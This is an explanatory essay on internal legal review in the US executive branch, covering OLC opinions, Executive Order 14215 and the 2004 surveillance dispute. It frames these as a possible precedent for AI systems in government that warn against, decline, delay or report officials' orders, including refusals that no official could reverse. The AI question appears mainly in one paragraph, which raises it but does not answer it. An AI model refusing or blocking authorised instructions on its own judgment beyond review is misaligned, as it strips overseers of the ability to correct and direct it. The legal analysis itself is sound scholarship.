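# Legal review inside the US executive branch as a precedent for AI objections to officials' orders

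## What is internal legal review, and how does it differ from a court's?

Most of what the US executive branch does never comes before a judge. If anyone checks whether an action is legal, it is usually someone who also works for the executive branch, and this checking is called internal legal review. In *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, an early 2025 essay in Executive Functions, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who headed one of the reviewing offices under President George W. Bush, puts the number of executive branch lawyers at more than 20,000, though he says the exact figure is elusive. They advise a workforce of about four million, from contracting officers up to the president.

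Some of these lawyers can only warn, while others can stop an agency from acting, at least until someone more senior overrules them. None of them has the power of a court, and the people whose plans they review can often fire them.

### The four institutions

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), in the Justice Department, gives the executive branch its authoritative legal opinions. It is very small: about two dozen lawyers, according to a Washington Post article that Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump’s Power Grabs* (2026) excerpts. Its head is an assistant attorney general whom the president nominates, the Senate confirms and the president can dismiss. The office serves the president and all the executive agencies, under authority that the attorney general delegates to it, and its duties include reviewing every proposed executive order for form and legality, according to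 the Office of Legal Counsel's *About the Office*. (Goldsmith suspected in early 2025 that the White House had sidelined it in this work.)

Each department or agency also has its own chief civilian lawyer, usually called the general counsel, who serves the head of that agency and must follow the Justice Department's reading of the law. In the large departments, the president appoints the general counsel with the Senate's consent and can remove him or her. Paul Ney led more than 12,000 lawyers as general counsel of the Defense Department, according to his biography in the Federalist Society's *General Counsel, Department of Veterans Affairs*. That would be roughly half of Goldsmith's total.

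Judge advocates are commissioned officers who serve as the armed forces' lawyers and advise commanders. Each commander's chief legal adviser is a staff judge advocate. The president nominates the most senior judge advocates, called judge advocates general, and the Senate confirms them. They too can lose their posts quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force on a single day in February 2025.

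An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The president appoints the inspectors general of the major departments with the Senate's consent and can remove them, but a statute requires him to notify Congress first. President Donald Trump's administration fired more than a dozen inspectors general less than a week into his second term. *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, by the advocacy group American Oversight, treats the firings as unlawful, while the White House Counsel's Office had concluded that the president had the authority to make them.

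So the president can remove the people who lead all four. The Supreme Court strengthened that power in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), when it voted six to three to strike down a law that let him remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for stated causes. The majority's reasoning, which extends well beyond that commission, was that the president must be able to remove people who exercise his power, because otherwise they would not answer to him and he would not answer to the voters for what they do.

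Most government lawyers, though, are career employees, and their position is much less settled. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Judge Jesse Furman, 2026) explains that under the law Congress wrote, the government may remove federal prosecutors, like millions of other federal employees, only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to respond. The administration had fired a prosecutor by email, citing Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency. Furman held the firing unlawful (Erich Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*).

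That ruling came from one trial judge, and other bodies disagree with it. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had already decided in March 2026 that no one, including Congress, could restrict the president's power to remove two immigration judges. A federal appeals court agreed to hear that case with all its judges sitting, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that *Slaughter* may also affect civil service tenure, although the justices did not rule on it. A career lawyer who tells a superior "you can't do that" therefore has formal protections, but their strength is uncertain.

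### What a court needs before it can act

Courts have long restrained executive officials. Habeas corpus, which prisoners use to challenge the legality of their detention, is older than the Constitution, as a speaker in Brookings' *Is it the courts job to check executive overreach* notes. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Supreme Court claimed the power to review whether statutes are constitutional. But a federal judge can rule on an official's act only when someone brings a case, meaning a live dispute between actual parties.

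The plaintiff must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused, and that a ruling could remedy. Believing that the government has broken the law is not enough. The question must also be one that courts can review. Congress has left some matters wholly to an agency's discretion, and judges treat others, many of them in foreign affairs, as belonging to the president and Congress.

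Rebecca Slaughter's lawsuit met all of these requirements. Trump fired her from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, and losing her office was an injury. She asked for a declaration that the removal was unlawful and an order restoring her to office, which would have repaired that injury. A district judge granted both. The court of appeals refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and ruled against her on 29 June 2026. A stranger who was outraged by the firing would not have had standing to sue.

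A plaintiff who wins in court gets a judgment that officials have to obey. A judge can declare an action unlawful and order officials to stop or undo it, and officials who defy the order risk being held in contempt. Only a higher court can reverse the judgment. Officials can still comply grudgingly. Goldsmith describes Justice Department lawyers in early 2025 reading restraining orders as narrowly as they could, then claiming a separate legal authority for whatever the administration was still doing. He also notes that earlier administrations had used the same tactics, though never on that scale.

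Much government activity fails one or more of these conditions. The people whom a secret programme affects may not know that it exists, a transfer of money between two accounts may injure nobody in particular, or the question may not have come up in a form that a judge has to answer. In August 2026 OLC concluded that executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications confidential, can cover his conversations with advisers who don't work for the government. Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who used to work at OLC, said that no court had directly tested the point, according to CNN's *Trump DOJ formally stakes out bold claim that presidential advisers outside government* (2026). Unless a court contradicts it, the OLC memo determines how the executive branch reads the law.

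### Review before the act and review after it

The other big difference is timing. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a memorandum to the office's own attorneys, tells them to address legal questions about future conduct and to avoid giving opinions on past conduct. An agency brings a proposal, the lawyers study it, and if they find it unlawful, they look for a lawful way to reach the same goal. The memo distinguishes this last step from the work of a court, which has no duty to help design a better policy after striking one down.

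An objection at this stage can work without leaving much trace. If the agency drops the plan, nobody is injured or sues, and the public may never hear of it. The memo makes a reasonable argument for keeping some advice of this kind confidential, which is that officials would hesitate to ask early if OLC routinely published its answers. But confidentiality also means that outsiders judging how well internal review works will tend to miss many of its successes, along with any approvals that stayed secret.

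A court usually comes in later, when the harm has begun or is close. Judges can move fast, with temporary orders that freeze a policy while the case goes on. *The Shifting Consequences of Legality* (2026) counts more than 150 cases in a year that ended in sanctions or stays of executive action. Even so, an unlawful act can have its intended effect before a court rules. In Dartmouth's *Former White House Lawyers Warn About Executive Abuses* (2026), Goldsmith discussed executive orders against law firms, universities and media organisations. He argued that the administration could expect to lose in court, but that this almost didn't matter because the orders had already frightened their targets.

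(The line between before and after is not perfectly clean. A judge can sometimes block a policy before it takes effect, and inspectors general, who are internal, spend much of their time on things that an agency has already done.)

Internal review starts earlier than a court's, but Goldsmith writes that executive branch lawyers are not detached in the way that judges are, and that they use principles of interpretation that favour presidential power. OLC acknowledges part of this in its memo, which says the office's analysis may reflect its job of helping the president reach his objectives within the law. The memo also requires OLC to give its best understanding of the law, even where that gets in the administration's way, and forbids it to act simply as an advocate for the plan. These instructions are in tension, and outsiders cannot easily see how a particular lawyer balances them.

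In court, a person injured by the government can argue against it, mostly in public. OLC's process provides for hearing from the agencies on each side of a disagreement, and sometimes from other interested agencies, but not from the people outside government who would bear the consequences.

### Advisory, binding and final checks

It helps to sort objections by what it takes to get past them.

An advisory check is an objection that the decision-maker may lawfully disregard. For example, a lawyer at the Department of Agriculture might tell a programme manager that the wording of a grant notice raises the risk of a lawsuit. The lawyer has done the job properly by giving that warning, even if the manager accepts the risk and publishes the notice unchanged.

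A binding check is an objection that officials must obey unless a superior inside the executive reverses it. For example, OLC's published opinions address many housekeeping questions, such as whether a statutory pay cap applies at the National Science Foundation. If OLC says the cap applies, the agency must keep its salaries under it, even if its director strongly disagrees, unless the attorney general or the president reverses the opinion. An override is an authorised superior's decision to proceed despite an objection. Goldsmith says that presidents have very rarely overridden objections on points of law, though nothing stops them from doing it more often.

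An objection is a final check if nobody inside the executive can reverse it. When a judge orders the Social Security Administration to pay a disability benefit it had refused, the agency can appeal to a higher court, but neither its commissioner nor the president can set the order aside.

"Final" here refers to legal power. OLC's memo warns the office's attorneys that their advice may "effectively be the final word" on issues that courts are unlikely to reach, and in practice it often is. But an OLC opinion on such an issue is still only a binding check in the sense used here, because the president could overturn it at any time. The president can't overturn a court's judgment, even a minor one about a disability payment.

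### The counter-majoritarian objection

The classic objection to judicial review is that it lets unelected judges stop elected leaders. It comes from the legal scholar Alexander Bickel, whose book *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962) called judicial review "a counter-majoritarian force in our system". When the Supreme Court strikes down a statute or "the action of an elected executive", Bickel wrote in a passage that The American Prospect (2005) reproduces, it thwarts the representatives of the people who are alive now. Voters did not choose the judges and cannot remove them. The argument also assumes, as *Dysfunction, Deference, and Judicial Review* points out, that what elected officials do meaningfully tracks what a majority wants. It has still been enormously influential, and constitutional theorists have spent the decades since trying to reconcile judicial review with democracy, an effort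 that Erwin Chemerinsky (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, considers misguided and impossible. According to another contributor to the symposium on SCOTUSblog, Bickel himself had disowned the book's core argument by the end of his career.

In its general form, the counter-majoritarian objection is that unelected judges, officials or machines should not defeat the decisions of elected leaders. Government lawyers are also unelected, but they work within a hierarchy headed by an elected president, which arguably weakens the objection in their case.

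An AI objection here means any act by which an AI system used in government warns against, declines, delays or reports an instruction it judges unlawful. An objection could be no more than what a cautious agency lawyer would do, or it could be a refusal that no official could reverse. The question is whether AI objections resemble the executive's internal checks more than they resemble a court, and whether that would answer the charge that unelected machines were overruling elected leaders. The answer depends largely on how the human checks work. For example, a small office of lawyers can tell the rest of the executive branch what the law is, even though they are all subordinate to the president.

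## Why do Office of Legal Counsel opinions bind the executive branch?

The statutes that authorise OLC to issue opinions do not expressly require anyone to follow those opinions. Agencies follow them because their authority comes from the president through the attorney general, and because agencies have long treated them as settling the matter.

### From the president to a small office

Article II of the Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". He can't carry out a law without deciding what it means, so his duty to execute the laws implies a power to interpret them. And because the Constitution vests the executive power in him, Goldsmith argues in *Executive Functions*, his interpretation binds everyone who works under him. The president's power to interpret the law is not very controversial. Clarke and Epps (2025), in *The Practice of Executive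 Constitutionalism*, note that scholars disagree about how far the executive's constitutional authority extends, but that few think the Constitution is only for the courts to interpret.

In 1793 George Washington tried to get this kind of advice from the Supreme Court. His secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson, asked the justices what the country's treaties required of it in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined to answer outside a lawsuit, and Chief Justice John Jay's reply pointed to the president's constitutional power to demand opinions from the heads of his departments. *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues, 2004) quotes the letter as early evidence that such judgments belong inside the executive branch.

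The Judiciary Act of 1789 created the attorney general and authorised that official to give legal opinions when the president or the head of a department asked for one. Three sections of the US Code now set out this power (28 U.S.C. 511 to 513). The attorney general must advise the president on request, department heads can require an opinion on legal questions that arise in their departments, and a separate section covers the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) explains that it does this work under another provision, which allows the attorney general to delegate it. The writings of OLC and its predecessors go back to 1933, but OLC began publishing its opinions only in January 1977.

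An OLC opinion has the force of an order because the president controls his subordinates. OLC answers on behalf of the attorney general, who answers on behalf of the president, so an agency head who ignores an opinion is in effect defying the person who can dismiss him. Agencies and officials also benefit from following the opinions. An opinion settles disputes between agencies, which seldom sue each other, and gives officials who rely on it practical protection from prosecution.

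OLC's treatment of independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose leaders Congress tried to protect from dismissal, fits this explanation. Under its 2010 memo, OLC's practice is to give such an agency an opinion only if the agency first agrees in writing to follow the conclusion. So OLC did not simply assume that its opinions were binding on agencies whose heads the president could not fire at will.

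An OLC opinion binds the agencies that answer to the president, but it is only advisory for the president himself. In Executive Functions, Goldsmith calls the president "the Supreme Court for the executive branch". Presidents seldom overrule their lawyers, though, because they are busy and often aren't lawyers. They may also prefer not to put their names to a disputed legal judgment.

A president who dislikes OLC's answers can also quietly ask someone else. Goldsmith says that only the president's ultimate authority is fixed in this arrangement. Some administrations have made OLC the central interpreter of the law, others have given that role to a committee of lawyers under the White House counsel, and presidents sometimes take advice from outside the government. OLC's power to bind the executive branch therefore depends on the president continuing to rely on it for that role.

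### How OLC produces an opinion

Suppose the Postal Service and the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal pension system, disagree about which of them must pay for some postal workers' pensions. OLC published an opinion on a very similar question in April 2024. The 2010 memo by David Barron, then OLC's acting head, describes how the office should handle a request to resolve such a dispute.

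At least one deputy, a senior lawyer in the office, and one attorney-adviser first decide whether OLC should answer the question. They look for a concrete question and a practical need for a written answer, most likely because two agencies are in a live dispute. They generally decline abstract questions and those likely to come up in a lawsuit involving the government.

Each agency then submits a detailed memo with its own legal analysis, and the two sides exchange memos so each can reply. OLC may also consult other agencies with relevant expertise, but it won't show them the request unless the requesting agency agrees. The White House counsel and the Justice Department's leaders do not have to supply a detailed analysis with their own requests, so some of the questions that matter most to the president can arrive with the least written argument.

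The deputy and the attorney-adviser research the question, agree on an outline and write an early draft, partly because drafting tends to expose holes in an argument. On constitutional questions, Barron told them to work from the Constitution's text, history, structure and purpose, and from the precedents of the courts and the executive branch. A second deputy reviews the draft alongside the key statutes, cases and agency memos, and then the head of the office and other attorneys with relevant expertise read it. If the office has had to rush, its lawyers should say so in their advice.

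OLC keeps the attorney general's office and the White House counsel informed while it works, but it ordinarily does not circulate drafts outside OLC. It may share part of a draft's analysis, for instance if it finds an issue that neither agency addressed. Paralegals check the citations, and both deputies and the attorney-adviser sign a control sheet. OLC then issues a signed memorandum that decides which of the two agencies must pay.

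OLC decides separately whether to publish an opinion. The attorneys who worked on it recommend for or against publication, a committee that includes at least one career attorney takes a preliminary view, and the affected agencies can object. Barron presumed that OLC should publish significant opinions. He thought prompt publication especially important when OLC had found a statutory requirement unconstitutional, since Congress needs to know why the executive is not complying. But OLC withholds opinions that would reveal classified information or interfere with law enforcement, and it can withhold others to protect internal deliberations and confidential legal advice.

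The delay can be days or years. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's list of releases, its opinion on the National Science Foundation's pay cap came out two days after its date in November 2023. Its opinion on the Treasury's cash balance and the 2021 debt limit is dated July 2021 and came out in April 2024. Much of OLC's controlling advice never goes through this procedure, because its lawyers also give advice orally and by email.

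### The written standards

The standards that OLC's lawyers now cite date from a scandal in 2004, when an OLC opinion approving harsh interrogation methods leaked. That December, nineteen former OLC lawyers published ten principles for the office. Johnsen (2007), one of the nineteen, describes them as the best of longstanding bipartisan practices. Goldsmith, who ran the office under George W. Bush, later endorsed the principles in a book, which gives some support to calling them bipartisan even though all nineteen lawyers had served at OLC during Bill Clinton's presidency.

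Dellinger and colleagues reject what they call the advocacy model, in which lawyers build "merely plausible legal arguments" for whatever their client wants to do. Their most demanding principle is that OLC should be more careful when courts are unlikely to review an action. Lawyers might otherwise be tempted to treat the action as lawful because nobody will ever be able to challenge it.

They also want OLC to stay on good terms with the White House and the agencies, and to avoid being "unnecessarily obstructionist". Good relations matter because OLC can only review what officials bring to it, and officials who expect a slow or hostile answer may not bring their most legally doubtful plans.

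In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, then the most senior official in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), issued *Best Practices for OLC Opinions*, which The Volokh Conspiracy describes as codifying the office's traditional methods. Barron's 2010 memo updated it. Barron was one of the nineteen signers of the 2004 principles, and he reused some of their language, including the central requirement that OLC give advice based on its "best understanding of what the law requires". The signers had also written that OLC's work should reflect "the views of the President who currently holds office". Barron left out that phrase and referred only to the executive branch's traditions and competencies and to the president's lawful objectives.

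### Neutral adjudicator or client's lawyer?

If a careful lawyer would conclude, but only narrowly, that a statute forbids the president's plan, the two models of OLC's role lead to different advice. On the neutral-adjudicator model, OLC should adopt the better reading, roughly as a court would, and tell the president no. On the client's-lawyer model, OLC should tell him that the plan is risky but defensible and leave the choice to him. The models lead to the same advice when a plan is plainly lawful or plainly unlawful, but OLC gets many close cases because agencies typically send it questions of particular complexity and importance.

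The nineteen former lawyers defend something close to the first model. A president who hears only the best argument for his plan doesn't learn that his lawyers think it is unlawful. He can't weigh their view and may well believe they have cleared the plan, and in many cases no court will ever correct him.

The argument for the second model is that the president holds the power to interpret the law, so a lawyer who insists on a single best reading takes arguable options away from him. Bob Bauer, White House counsel under Barack Obama, has argued that the "best view" standard is unreasonable in many national security crises, according to Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is ‘Bullshit’*. Attorney General Pam Bondi went further on her first day in office in 2025, when she told Justice Department lawyers to "zealously advance, protect, and defend their client's interests".

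In Executive Functions, Goldsmith responds to Bondi that zeal generally makes sense for lawyers in court but is dangerous in advice given before the government acts. In court, an opponent argues the other side and a judge decides, but OLC's advice may be the only legal review a plan ever gets.

The client's-lawyer model also does not easily explain why OLC opinions should bind anyone. An ordinary client can ignore a lawyer's advice or hire another lawyer, but an agency can do neither with OLC. If an OLC opinion means only that a respectable argument exists for the president's plan, it seems odd for it to override the contrary view of every other lawyer in the executive branch. The president could still order them to comply, but they would then be bound mainly by his order rather than by OLC's legal reasoning.

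Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked at OLC and in Obama's White House, takes a position between the two models. He thinks OLC should give its best view of the law, but that it legitimately sees the law "through a particular lens" because it belongs to the executive branch. He relies on James Madison's argument that each branch needs the means and the motive to resist encroachment by the others. OLC's lawyers take part in that contest, so Morrison does not expect "true" neutrality from them, though he denies that they are advocates.

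Dehn (2010), in *Institutional Advocacy, Constitutional Obligations, and Professional Responsibilities*, thinks this position is tenuous. Dehn, a former judge advocate who was teaching at West Point, points out that government lawyers swear to support the Constitution, not the branch or official they work for, and have professional duties to give independent and candid advice. In response to Madison, he argues that the executive can resist encroachment with an objective account of what each branch may do. He considers leaning towards the executive unnecessary and says that over time it may produce a consistent error in one direction. He contrasts this position with the Army's rules, which identify a military lawyer's client as the Army itself, partly because lawyers tend to start shaping their advice to suit the commander they see every day.

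Morrison and Dehn both accept that OLC leans towards the executive, and Morrison refers to the "generally pro-executive tenor" of its opinions. Berman (2021), in *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel*, goes further and argues that OLC gives the executive a powerful weapon in its conflicts with Congress, despite its reputation for neutrality. Mittal (2015) describes a charge that OLC is under pressure to "rubber-stamp" presidential actions. OLC's opinions on targeted killing and on the use of force in Libya revived that worry. So the dispute is mostly about whether the lean is legitimate. Dehn seems right that Madison's argument doesn't require it. Morrison's view is more persuasive on questions that the legal materials don't settle, since a lawyer then has to start from some idea of what the presidency is for. Dehn concedes that he and Morrison may not differ much in practice.

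### How OLC treats its own precedents

Morrison's larger project examined whether OLC follows its earlier opinions. He reviewed all 1,191 opinions that OLC had made public from the start of Jimmy Carter's presidency in January 1977 to the end of Obama's first year in January 2010. He found that OLC rarely departs from its earlier opinions, according to Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010).

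This is good evidence of a habit, but it has limits. The sample contains only opinions that OLC chose to publish or otherwise made public, so it would omit any secret opinion that a later secret opinion reversed. A low rate of reversal is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that OLC's precedents hold presidents back or that they already favour presidents, who then have little reason to want them changed. Goldsmith thinks the precedents generally favour presidential power but still often constrain it.

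Morrison thinks OLC is right to make a habit of following its precedents, partly because it gains credibility when it follows them instead of its clients' wishes. He would give special weight to precedents about presidential power, because they record a practice that even courts consult. He would also let OLC depart from a precedent to accommodate a new president's settled constitutional views, as long as it discloses the change and the new advice is really its own. But he thinks a new head of OLC who merely disagrees with an old opinion should leave it in place.

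Dehn argues that the Office's lean towards the executive undermines the case for treating its opinions as binding. If each opinion leans slightly that way, following precedent preserves the lean and lets later lawyers build on it. In the Army legal offices where he worked, lawyers treated an earlier opinion as authoritative but not necessarily binding, and simple legal error was usually enough to overturn it.

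A long series of OLC opinions may contain only one piece of legal analysis. *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) provides a well-known example. The Supreme Court considered whether a president could fill vacancies without the Senate's consent during a break within a session of Congress, and the majority observed that presidents' legal advisers had almost unanimously said yes. *The Value of OLC Opinions That Cite Precedent* (Blackman, 2014) quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's reply that no adviser had approved the practice before 1921 and that later approvals "rested more on precedent than on independent examination". In 1996, for instance, OLC had treated the question as settled because of an earlier attorney general's opinion. Blackman adds that courts do this too, citing an old and obviously wrong decision without examining it again.

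Maurer, a retired judge advocate, makes a similar complaint about OLC's December 2025 opinion on seizing Venezuela's president. He says the opinion relied solely on two earlier OLC opinions for a crucial point about presidential war powers.

OLC sometimes reverses its own opinions. In January 2025, at the end of Joe Biden's presidency, it abandoned Obama-era opinions about what counts as an "office under the United States" and returned to Reagan-era ones. Tillman (2025), in *Biden Office of Legal Counsel Departs From Obama-Era opinions*, suspects that OLC did not want to have to defend a position that the Supreme Court might reject. Under Trump, OLC issued four opinions between July 2025 and September 2026 whose titles begin with "Reconsidering", including one that revisits a 2022 opinion about federal money for abortion-related travel. Morrison's sample ended in 2010, so it can't show whether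 OLC has become less likely to follow precedent since then.

### Executive Order 14215

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Its opening section relies on the central claim of unitary executive theory, that the Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power. The order defends this claim with the same argument about accountability to voters that the majority later used in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

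Section 7 applies the theory to legal interpretation. Under it, the president and the attorney general, who acts under the president's "supervision and control", provide authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch. Every employee must follow the president's and attorney general's legal opinions when doing official work. No employee may present a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, unless the president authorises it or the attorney general does so in writing.

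The attorney general's opinions already bound the ordinary departments, and the president could already reverse them. The order's clearest change is to extend the rule to independent agencies, which OLC had previously asked to promise in writing that they would follow its opinions. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. Section 7 also turns a custom among lawyers into a direct instruction to every employee.

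The section doesn't mention OLC, although OLC's opinions presumably count as the attorney general's. It also sets no procedure for the president to follow before his view of the law becomes controlling, so he does not have to ask for advice, hear from the agencies or write down his reasons.

On a literal reading, the ban covers only what employees present as the position of the United States, so a government lawyer who thinks the president is wrong could apparently still warn a superior in private that a plan is illegal. But if the president has already given his opinion on the point, the superior has to follow it, so the warning can only be advisory.

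Goldsmith, in Executive Functions, reads section 7 as consistent with the traditional idea that the attorney general interprets the law subject to the president's correction. He also thinks the idea of the president as chief interpreter has a long history and considerable support in recent Supreme Court decisions. But he worries about the emphasis on "supervision and control", which he takes to mean that the president will actively decide legal questions instead of leaving nearly all of them to lawyers with some detachment. In his order on birthright citizenship, Trump had already decided one such question by adopting a reading of the Fourteenth Amendment that conflicted with an earlier OLC opinion and making that reading binding on every department.

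Goldsmith argues that the president's authority to settle a legal question doesn't excuse him from considering the law first, though a defender of the order could say that having the last word means exactly that. He compares the president to judges, who hold the judicial power under the Constitution but would not be doing their job properly if they decided cases without regard to the law. This seems correct, but section 7 gives nobody inside the executive branch a way to make the president consider the law.

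OLC has apparently not updated its guidance to reflect these changes. Its 2025 and 2026 releases include no replacement for the 2010 memo, whose only visible amendment is a 2022 note about requests for unpublished opinions. Maurer found the memo still on OLC's website in March 2026. Two months later, Shaub (2026), in *A New Low?*, treated it as the standard that applies across administrations and accused OLC of flouting it by answering an abstract question about presidential records. The memo still describes asking independent agencies for a written promise, although section 7 treats their obedience as automatic. *Trump v. Slaughter* has also since removed much of the protection from dismissal that made the promise necessary.

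## What made the president retreat in the 2004 surveillance dispute?

On 11 March 2004 George W. Bush renewed a secret surveillance programme that the Justice Department had refused to certify as lawful. The department's refusal was advisory and did not bind him. Six days later he decided to stop or change the activities its lawyers had objected to. No court had ruled against him, and very few people knew about the dispute.

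Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from a review of the surveillance programme that Congress ordered from the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In 2009 they published a short *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* and wrote a much longer classified one. The government released the classified report in April 2015, with many passages blacked out, after The New York Times sued for it.

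### The programme and the signature

Bush signed the first authorisation on 4 October 2001, about three weeks after the September 11 attacks. The NSA, which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, gave the programme the cover name Stellar Wind. The agency intercepted the content of international phone calls and internet messages when it had reason to link one of the parties to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected telephone and internet metadata in bulk. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Analysts used it to trace chains of contacts from a suspect.

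The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a special court before conducting this kind of surveillance inside the United States. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, thought that process was too slow. Bush relied instead on his powers as commander in chief and on the resolution in which Congress had authorised military force after the attacks.

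Each authorisation lasted about 45 days, and Bush had signed 43 by December 2006. Before each renewal, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. OLC considered whether the threat still justified warrantless searches, and the attorney general then certified the authorisation "as to form and legality".

No law required the attorney general's signature. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, told the inspectors general that the signature reassured the people in private companies who were cooperating and the NSA, which was doing something it had never done before. He also thought it would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general ever looked into the programme.

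The short renewal periods gave the Justice Department some leverage. An attorney general with doubts could decline to sign the next authorisation without needing to start a fight.

### What Goldsmith and Philbin found

John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions that supported the programme. He was the only lawyer in the office who knew about it, because the White House controlled access and never cleared his boss, Jay Bybee. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. Four weeks later, Yoo wrote his first opinion directly addressing the programme and acknowledged in it that the office had not given the opinion its usual review.

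Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security, and that Congress had not clearly tried to restrict it. When he left the department in May 2003, Patrick Philbin, a Justice Department lawyer who had specialised in telecommunications law, took over his work on the file. Philbin noticed that Yoo had ignored a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. This time limit makes it hard to argue that Congress didn't mean the law to apply in wartime. Yoo had also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a leading Supreme Court case on how the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress.

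Philbin visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the programme worked, and he came to believe that Yoo had also described some of the agency's activities inaccurately. If Philbin was right, Yoo's legal analysis couldn't justify those activities, however well reasoned it was.

The NSA's own lawyers might have caught this, but David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, would not let them read the opinions. The agency's general counsel said Addington read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure line. An NSA lawyer who worked on the programme told the Justice Department's inspector general that this didn't trouble him, because he mainly cared whether the department was comfortable with the programme.

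Jack Goldsmith became head of OLC in October 2003 and joined Philbin's review in November. They worked on a replacement argument that Congress had effectively exempted surveillance of al-Qaeda from FISA when it authorised force against those responsible for the attacks. They thought this argument covered the interception of al-Qaeda's communications, but doubted that it covered everything else the NSA was collecting.

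The Justice Department's lawyers judged Stellar Wind by a more lenient standard than OLC's usual "best view" of the law. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, told the inspector general that for a programme already under way, OLC should ask only whether reasonable legal arguments supported continuing it. Parts of Stellar Wind failed even this test, which is close to the one that defenders of the client's-lawyer model want OLC to use all the time.

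In December 2003 Goldsmith and Philbin told Gonzales and Addington that the programme might not survive in its current form. But Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to certify it again that month and in January, because he had not yet concluded that the programme itself was illegal.

### From 4 to 12 March

The White House cleared Comey to know about the programme in February 2004, after resisting for weeks. (The Justice Department's volume of the classified report gives the date as 17 February. The joint summary gives 12 March, which can't be right, because Comey had already refused to certify the programme by then.) On Thursday 4 March he explained the problems to Ashcroft over lunch, and Ashcroft told him to "just fix it". Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill with severe gallstone pancreatitis and went into hospital. The programme's authorisation was due to expire on 11 March.

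On Friday Goldsmith advised Comey that he could exercise the attorney general's powers, and the department sent Gonzales a copy of the advice. Gonzales asked OLC the same day for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith and Philbin reread the opinions and decided that they did not cover the program, and on Saturday they told Gonzales and Addington that certain activities should stop. Goldsmith later said that Gonzales's request had forced OLC to act. On Sunday the two White House officials replied that they disagreed.

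Gonzales tried again early on Tuesday 9 March, asking for a 30-day extension until Ashcroft was well enough to sign. Goldsmith refused to recommend one. At noon Cheney told a meeting that excluded the Justice Department's lawyers that Bush might have to renew the programme without the department's approval. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, which received leads from the programme, answered that he "could have a problem with that". That afternoon Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives. Comey conceded that the programme was valuable, but said he could not support certain activities unless the White House changed them.

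On Wednesday Bush had Cheney brief eight congressional leaders, with nobody from the Justice Department present. Gonzales said the leaders' consensus was that the programme should continue. Three of them, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, later disputed that there had been such a consensus.

Gonzales said Bush then sent him and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to see Ashcroft in intensive care. Ashcroft's wife had asked that nobody call her husband for another day or two, but she took a call from Bush and Card at 6:45 p.m. and learned that Gonzales and Card were on their way. Comey heard about the visit at around seven and rushed to the hospital, where Goldsmith and Philbin joined him. Comey also called Mueller, who told the FBI agents guarding Ashcroft not to let anyone remove Comey from the room.

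Gonzales and Card came in at 7:35 with the new authorisation in an envelope. Ashcroft had had surgery the day before and, according to Philbin, was on morphine. Comey told the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2007 that Ashcroft lifted his head from the pillow and strongly stated his legal objections. Ashcroft then said his view didn't matter, because he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

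Gonzales testified that he and Card had gone to tell Ashcroft what the congressional leaders thought, and he disputed Goldsmith's account that Ashcroft had said he was not prepared to sign anything. But according to Mueller's notes, Card acknowledged the next day that Bush had sent them to get Ashcroft's certification.

Bush signed the new authorisation on the morning of Thursday 11 March, and Gonzales certified it in the attorney general's place. In it, Bush asserted that his powers as commander in chief displaced FISA and any other conflicting law. Gonzales called Goldsmith around noon and said that the president had interpreted the law and the department should not contradict him.

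Comey and Goldsmith each drafted a letter of resignation. Ashcroft's chief of staff thought Ashcroft would probably resign too, and urged Comey to wait so they could resign together. At about 1:30 on Friday morning, Mueller wrote out a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme. He wrote that he would have to resign if Bush ordered the bureau to keep taking part without further legal advice from the attorney general.

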